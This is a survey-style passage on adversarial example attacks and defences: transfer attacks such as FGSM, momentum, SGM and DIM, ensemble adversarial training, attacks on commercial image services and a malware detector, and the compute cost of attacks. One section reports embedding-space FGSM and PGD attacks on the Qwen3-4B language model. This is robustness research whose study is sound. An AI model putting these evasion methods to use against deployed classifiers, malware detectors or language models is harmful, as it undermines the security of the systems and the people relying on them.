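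With Inception v3 as the source, Inception v4 as the target and ε = 16, FGSM succeeded on 28.2% of images, the plain iterative attack on 22.8% and the momentum attack on 48.8%. On the source itself, the momentum attack succeeded on 100% of images and FGSM on 72.3%. Across the 12 pairings of undefended networks, the momentum attack beat FGSM by 10 to 37 percentage points. Dong and colleagues used it to win both attack contests at a 2017 competition held with NIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

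#### Input diversity

The diverse inputs method (DIM) randomly resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size before computing each gradient. This favours changes that fool the source model at many positions and scales rather than just one. Those changes are more likely to fool another network, for much the same reason that varied training images help a classifier generalise.

#### Skip connections

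The skip gradient method, SGM, alters how the attacker computes the gradient on a residual network. Each block in such a network adds a correction f(z) to its input z, and the input itself passes through unchanged along a "skip connection". In one dimension, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by 1 + f′(z) at each block. SGM uses 1 + γf′(z) instead, with γ between 0 and 1. Over two blocks, the factor becomes

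1 + γ( f₁′ + f₂′ ) + γ² f₁′f₂′

In a network with two residual blocks, the Skip Gradient Method (SGM) with γ = 0.5 halves the gradient contributions that pass through one residual branch and quarters the contribution that passes through both. A larger share of the remaining gradient therefore comes through the skip connections. SGM is based on the assumption that this part is less specific to the source model. It changes only the gradient calculation, so the source model's predictions stay the same.

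#### The gains in one benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than 100 transfer attacks under common settings. For the attacks below, they used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a ResNet-50 as the source, a budget of 16/255 and, for the iterative attacks, ten steps. The table shows error rates, with the last two columns averaged from the results for individual models:

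| Attack | Source | Seven undefended targets | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Plain iterative | 99.6% | 19.6% | 24.6% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| Momentum with SGM | 100.0% | 47.2% | 34.9% |
| Momentum with DIM | 98.7% | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% |

On undefended targets, momentum alone beat FGSM by about 6 points, much less than in most of Dong and colleagues' tests. Adding SGM increased the lead to 19 points, and adding DIM increased it to 22. OPS, the strongest attack in the table, combines gradients from many transformed and randomly altered versions of the input, and it beat FGSM by 68 points.

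FGSM's success depends heavily on the kind of target. It caused errors on 54.6% of images for VGG-16, a convolutional network like the source, but on only 11.9% for a vision transformer. OPS reached 90.6% on the same transformer, so FGSM's low rate was weak evidence that the transformer could resist transferred examples.

### Ensemble adversarial training

The history of ensemble adversarial training, which uses single-step examples from other, fixed networks, shows how much a weak transfer attack can underestimate a model's vulnerability. Tramèr and colleagues tested their best model trained this way, an Inception ResNet v2, with five attack methods, each run on three networks not used in its training and on the three combined. The model misclassified 20.2% of unmodified images and 27.0% under the worst of these 20 attacks. Under its own worst attack, the same design misclassified 44.4%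 with standard training and 34.5% with ordinary single-step adversarial training.

FGSM examples transferred best among the attacks compared. Iterative examples transferred less well. Single-step examples with a random start also transferred less well than FGSM, probably because the random move wastes part of the perturbation budget.

The model also did well against attacks that other people had designed. In the first development round of the 2017 competition, it finished first among 70 defences with an average accuracy of 95.3%. The organisers had chosen images that were easy to classify, and the model's accuracy on them without an attack was 97.9%.

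Adding momentum to the iterative attack weakened this result. Dong and colleagues attacked the same model with examples made on six other networks, counting only images that the model had originally classified correctly. FGSM succeeded on 6.4% of them, the plain iterative attack on 9.9% and the momentum attack on 23.3%. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that the skip-connection attack had cut the model's accuracy to 22%. Their own strongest transferred attack had left it at 73%.

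Tramèr and colleagues note that ensemble training still gives some protection against the newer attacks, but they consider training on multi-step examples the better defence, including against black-box attackers.

### Where a single step is still competitive

With one undefended source model, FGSM still beat the plain iterative attack on all 12 targets in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. It also beat momentum on one of them, a ResNet-50 protected by DiffPure, a defence that uses an image-generating model to clean the input. On that target, FGSM caused errors on 15.8% of images, compared with 13.3% for momentum and 15.0% for momentum with SGM. Other newer methods did better, with momentum with DIM reaching 19.9% and OPS 88.9%.

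The adversarially trained target had an error rate between 39.7% and 41.4% under every attack in the table except OPS. The model would probably have made most of these errors on unmodified images too, so FGSM's 40.0% does not show that it transfers well to robust models.

#### Commercial image services

Mao and colleagues tested transfer attacks on image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They sent 36,000 altered images for object recognition and used regression to separate each attack's effect from those of the source model and the service. Relative to a universal perturbation, FGSM raised the misclassification rate by 7.3 points and a single step towards the least likely class raised it by 7.8. PGD raised it by only 0.3 points, and R+FGSM, which takes a single step from a random start, made no measurable difference. FGSM also beat PGD on gender recognition, but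 by a smaller margin.

These results support using one step instead of plain PGD against a hidden system. Mao and colleagues did not test momentum or the later transfer methods, so one step may not be the best choice. The services may also have changed since 2022.

An iterative attack that does worse than FGSM may also just have poor settings. Zhang and colleagues attacked Google's image service with 100 images and five iterative methods, four with momentum. The average success rate was 23.6% with the usual settings and 35.2% after they adjusted settings such as the number of steps. Further changes to the methods raised it by another 10.8 points.

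#### Choosing the wrong answer

A single step looks less suitable when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. *SoK* (2023) ran targeted transfer attacks for 100 steps instead of the usual 40 and found that most improved. Wang and colleagues used 300 steps for their targeted tests. Neither tested a single-step targeted attack, but both suggest that causing a chosen error on a hidden model takes many more steps than causing any error at all.

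#### Malware detection

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked a random forest trained to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and its output changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network to imitate the forest's outputs and computed the attacks on that network.

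FGSM caused more errors than ten-step PGD at all eight perturbation budgets tested. At ε = 0.15, with each feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the forest misclassified 52.9% of samples under FGSM and 43.7% under PGD. It misclassified 11.8% of unmodified samples, so the attacks added about 41 and 32 percentage points.

Alevcan and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. Another possible cause is that PGD's changes were on average 21% shorter in Euclidean length. A tree changes its output only when a feature crosses a threshold, and an attack that moves every feature by the full ε should cross more thresholds.

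The experiment tested only one pair of models and did not include a momentum attack. It changed the 30 numbers that described each program, not the program itself. Some of those changes may be impossible to make in a program that still runs, so the success rates are probably higher than a real attacker could achieve.

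## How much time does a single step save?

FGSM takes roughly a twentieth as long as 20-step PGD and about one two-thousandth as long as AutoAttack. In adversarial training, replacing seven-step PGD with FGSM usually makes training only about four times faster, because updating the weights takes time with either attack.

### Counting passes

Computing gradients takes up most of an attack's running time. Each gradient requires a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to differentiate it. If we count the two together as one pass, FGSM takes one pass per image and 20-step PGD takes 20. The strongest MNIST test by Mądry and colleagues, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, takes 2,000.

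Training times from Wong and colleagues give a rough conversion into seconds. Their graphics card, an RTX 2080 Ti, ran about 3,900 passes a second for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At that speed, attacking a test set of 10,000 images would take:

| Attack | Passes per image | Passes in total | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 10,000 | 3 seconds |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 200,000 | 51 seconds |
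| PGD, 100 steps and 20 restarts | 2,000 | 20 million | 85 minutes |

The tester also has to run one more forward pass on each finished image to check whether it fools the network. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, this check adds a third to FGSM's running time but less than 2% to that of 20-step PGD. PGD then takes about 15 times as long as FGSM, instead of 20 times.

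### Measured times

Timings that cover only the computation are nearly proportional to the number of passes. On an RTX 3070, *Focused Adversarial Attacks* (2022) measured 139 milliseconds for FGSM and 705 milliseconds for five steps of PGD, which is 5.1 times as long.

Fixed costs make the ratio smaller. *CosPGD* (2023) timed PGD on a network that estimates how each pixel moves between two video frames, and included the time for loading data and saving results:

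| PGD steps | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 5.90 | 7.73 | 12.23 | 20.98 | 37.45 |

Each step added about 0.85 minutes to a fixed time of about 3.3 minutes. By that estimate, a single step would take 4.2 minutes, and 20 steps would take only about five times as long.

Restarts can also take less time than the pass count implies. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), APGD took 6 minutes 45 seconds with one restart and 22 minutes 6 seconds with five, or 3.3 times as long. This is probably because attack programs often skip images that an earlier run has already made the model misclassify.

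#### AutoAttack

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, timed several attacks on a PGD-trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The standard version of AutoAttack, which includes targeted runs, took about 100 times as long as 20-step PGD, which works out to about 2,000 times as long as FGSM.

Counting passes on another network gives almost the same figure. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) tested a wide residual network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. AutoAttack used 42.0 million forward and 10.4 million backward passes on it. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, that is about 2,100 times as long as FGSM takes on 10,000 images.

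The amount of computation depends on how robust the model is, because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once one of its attacks succeeds. On a defence with 1.35% accuracy under attack, it needed 3.1 million forward and 2.3 million backward passes. On the TRADES network, 5,308 images survived every attack, and each used all 5,000 queries of the gradient-free search. Those queries account for about 63% of the forward passes on that network.

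Later attacks come close to AutoAttack's results in a fraction of the time. Gao and colleagues' method targets, in turn, the three wrong classes with the highest predicted probabilities, using up to 20 steps for each. It took about twice as long as 20-step PGD. On the PGD-trained ResNet-18, accuracy was 51.1% under PGD, 46.7% under the new method and 46.1% under AutoAttack. A tester who does not have time to run AutoAttack therefore has much better options than a single-step attack.

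### Savings in training

Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch, for the weights. FGSM training adds one for the images, for a total of two, while seven-step PGD training adds seven, for a total of eight. FGSM training should therefore be four times faster than PGD training.

Wong and colleagues measured a factor of 4.1 per epoch on the same graphics card. They also timed "free" adversarial training, an earlier method that uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the image. The table shows how long each method took to reach 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

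| Training method | Passes per update | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 2 | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 |
| PGD, seven steps | 8 | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 |
| "Free" training | 1 | 13.1 | 80 | 17.4 |

Overall, FGSM training was only 2.8 times as fast as PGD training, because it needed 15 epochs instead of ten. "Free" training had the shortest epochs but needed so many that it took as long as PGD.

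The single step also accounts for only a small part of the best-known speed-up in adversarial training. On the same card, the original PGD training code of Mądry and colleagues would have taken 4,966 minutes, or nearly 83 hours. Wong and colleagues cut PGD training to 17.5 minutes with a different network, a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. Switching from PGD to single-step FGSM then cut the training time to 6.3 minutes.

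#### When the saving differs from four

Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned a Swin transformer on Caltech256 for 40 epochs, using an A100 graphics card:

| Weights updated | No attack | FGSM | PGD, seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.3 hours | 3.8 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Final layer only | 0.7 hours | 2.3 hours | 12.0 hours |

In both rows, each attack step adds about 1.6 hours. FGSM was 3.5 times as fast as PGD when updating all the weights and 5.2 times as fast when updating only the final layer. The speedup is larger in the second case because updating one layer is so quick that the attack takes up nearly all the time.

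In Pan and Yao's benchmark, plain FGSM training was about 3.5 times as fast as PGD training on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Additions that make single-step training more reliable can eliminate this saving. On Tiny-ImageNet, plain FGSM took 2.3 hours and PGD took 7.9, but GradAlign took 10.0. LIET kept most of the saving, at 3.2 hours. FGSM-PGI took 3.1 hours but needed 18.6 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 4.6 for plain FGSM.

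### Success rate and successes per second

A weak attack can produce more adversarial examples per second than a strong one if it is fast enough. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, measured both rates on language models. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The researchers made small changes to these numbers and counted a success when the model gave the kind of response the attack aimed for. On Qwen3-4B, an open model, they found:

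| Attack | Success rate | Inputs per second | Successes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.6% | 5.1 | 0.65 |
| PGD, ten steps | 35.6% | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| FGSM with a predicted gradient | 6.8% | 60.5 | 4.11 |

PGD succeeded 2.8 times as often as FGSM but took about ten times as long per input, so FGSM produced about 3.6 times as many successes per second.

These attacks require direct access to the model's embeddings. The altered embeddings need not correspond to any text a user could type, so the results do not measure how often an attack through ordinary text would work.

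#### Predicting the gradient

The third attack in the table avoids the backward pass. Ciosek and colleagues computed exact gradients for a set of training inputs and fitted a linear function that estimates the gradient from the model's internal values. For a new input, they ran the model forward only to the layer they needed, estimated the gradient and took the usual sign step.

Approximating the gradient made each attack about 12 times as fast as FGSM but roughly halved the success rate, so successes per second rose more than sixfold. An approximate gradient can suffice because the step depends only on the signs of the slopes, and the attack can still succeed when some signs are wrong.

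The speed figures don't include the time needed to fit the predictor. In one set-up with a different model, the time saved made up for the fitting time only after between 1,280 and 2,113 attacked inputs. The predictor may also need refitting when the model or the kind of input changes. The method gave less favourable results on a second benchmark.

#### Why throughput can mislead

Successes per second is a useful measure for someone who has nearly unlimited inputs and does not mind which ones succeed. It is little help in judging whether a particular input is vulnerable, because repeating a deterministic step gives the same result.

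Suppose a tester has 1,000 inputs and the Qwen3-4B rates apply to them. FGSM finishes in just over three minutes with 126 successes, and running it again adds none. PGD takes about 12 minutes to reach 126 successes but reaches 356 after 33 minutes. FGSM is therefore a better choice than PGD only if the tester has less than 12 minutes. The predicted gradient finishes in 17 seconds, but with only 68 successes.

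Ten single steps from random starts could succeed more often than one, but they take as much computation as one ten-step run of PGD, so they are no faster.

### When speed matters

Speed matters most in adversarial training, where the attack runs on every batch and the best single-step methods give up little robustness. Wong and colleagues argue that a weak attack can be enough to train a model, even though testing it requires a strong one.

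A moderately strong test takes little compute compared with training. Fifteen epochs of FGSM training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take 1.5 million passes, while a 20-step PGD test on 10,000 images takes 200,000, or 13% as many. Testing a finished model with FGSM alone would save most of that 13%, but the saving is too small to justify the weaker test.

Tests during training need to be faster. Gao and colleagues point out that AutoAttack is impractical for choosing the best saved weights, which requires a test after every epoch. Pan and Yao instead used ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images. That takes 10,000 passes, about a tenth of an epoch of FGSM training, and unlike an FGSM test it can reveal catastrophic overfitting.

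#### Large sweeps

The differences add up when a study covers many models. At 3,900 passes a second, testing 500 networks on 10,000 images each would take about 21 minutes with FGSM, seven hours with 20-step PGD and a month with AutoAttack.

A faster attack can change a study's conclusions, though. *Beyond Accuracy*, which used FGSM and PGD to compare image classifiers, found two set-ups that improved robustness under its own test but not under AutoAttack. These differences were not statistically significant.

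Testing fewer images is often a better way to save time than weakening the attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) used 128 images for quick checks and 1,024 for detailed ones. The detailed checks still took several hours on an A100.

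On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, running FGSM on the full test set takes 10,000 passes. With the same number of passes, a tester could run 20-step PGD on 500 randomly chosen images and get an accuracy within about 4.4 points of the full PGD result of 45.8%, 95 times out of 100. FGSM on all 10,000 images overstates that result by 10.3 points, and adding more images would not correct the error.

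#### A first check before a costly test

FGSM can also remove some images before a longer test begins. On the same network, about 31 of every 100 test images are classified correctly at first but misclassified after FGSM, so later attacks can skip them. The time saved is limited because AutoAttack spends most of its time on images that withstand every attack.

A first attack slightly stronger than a single step can also save time. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) ran a quick attack of at most ten iterations before AutoAttack, which made the whole test up to twice as fast. The test was no weaker, because the full AutoAttack still ran on every image where the first attack failed.
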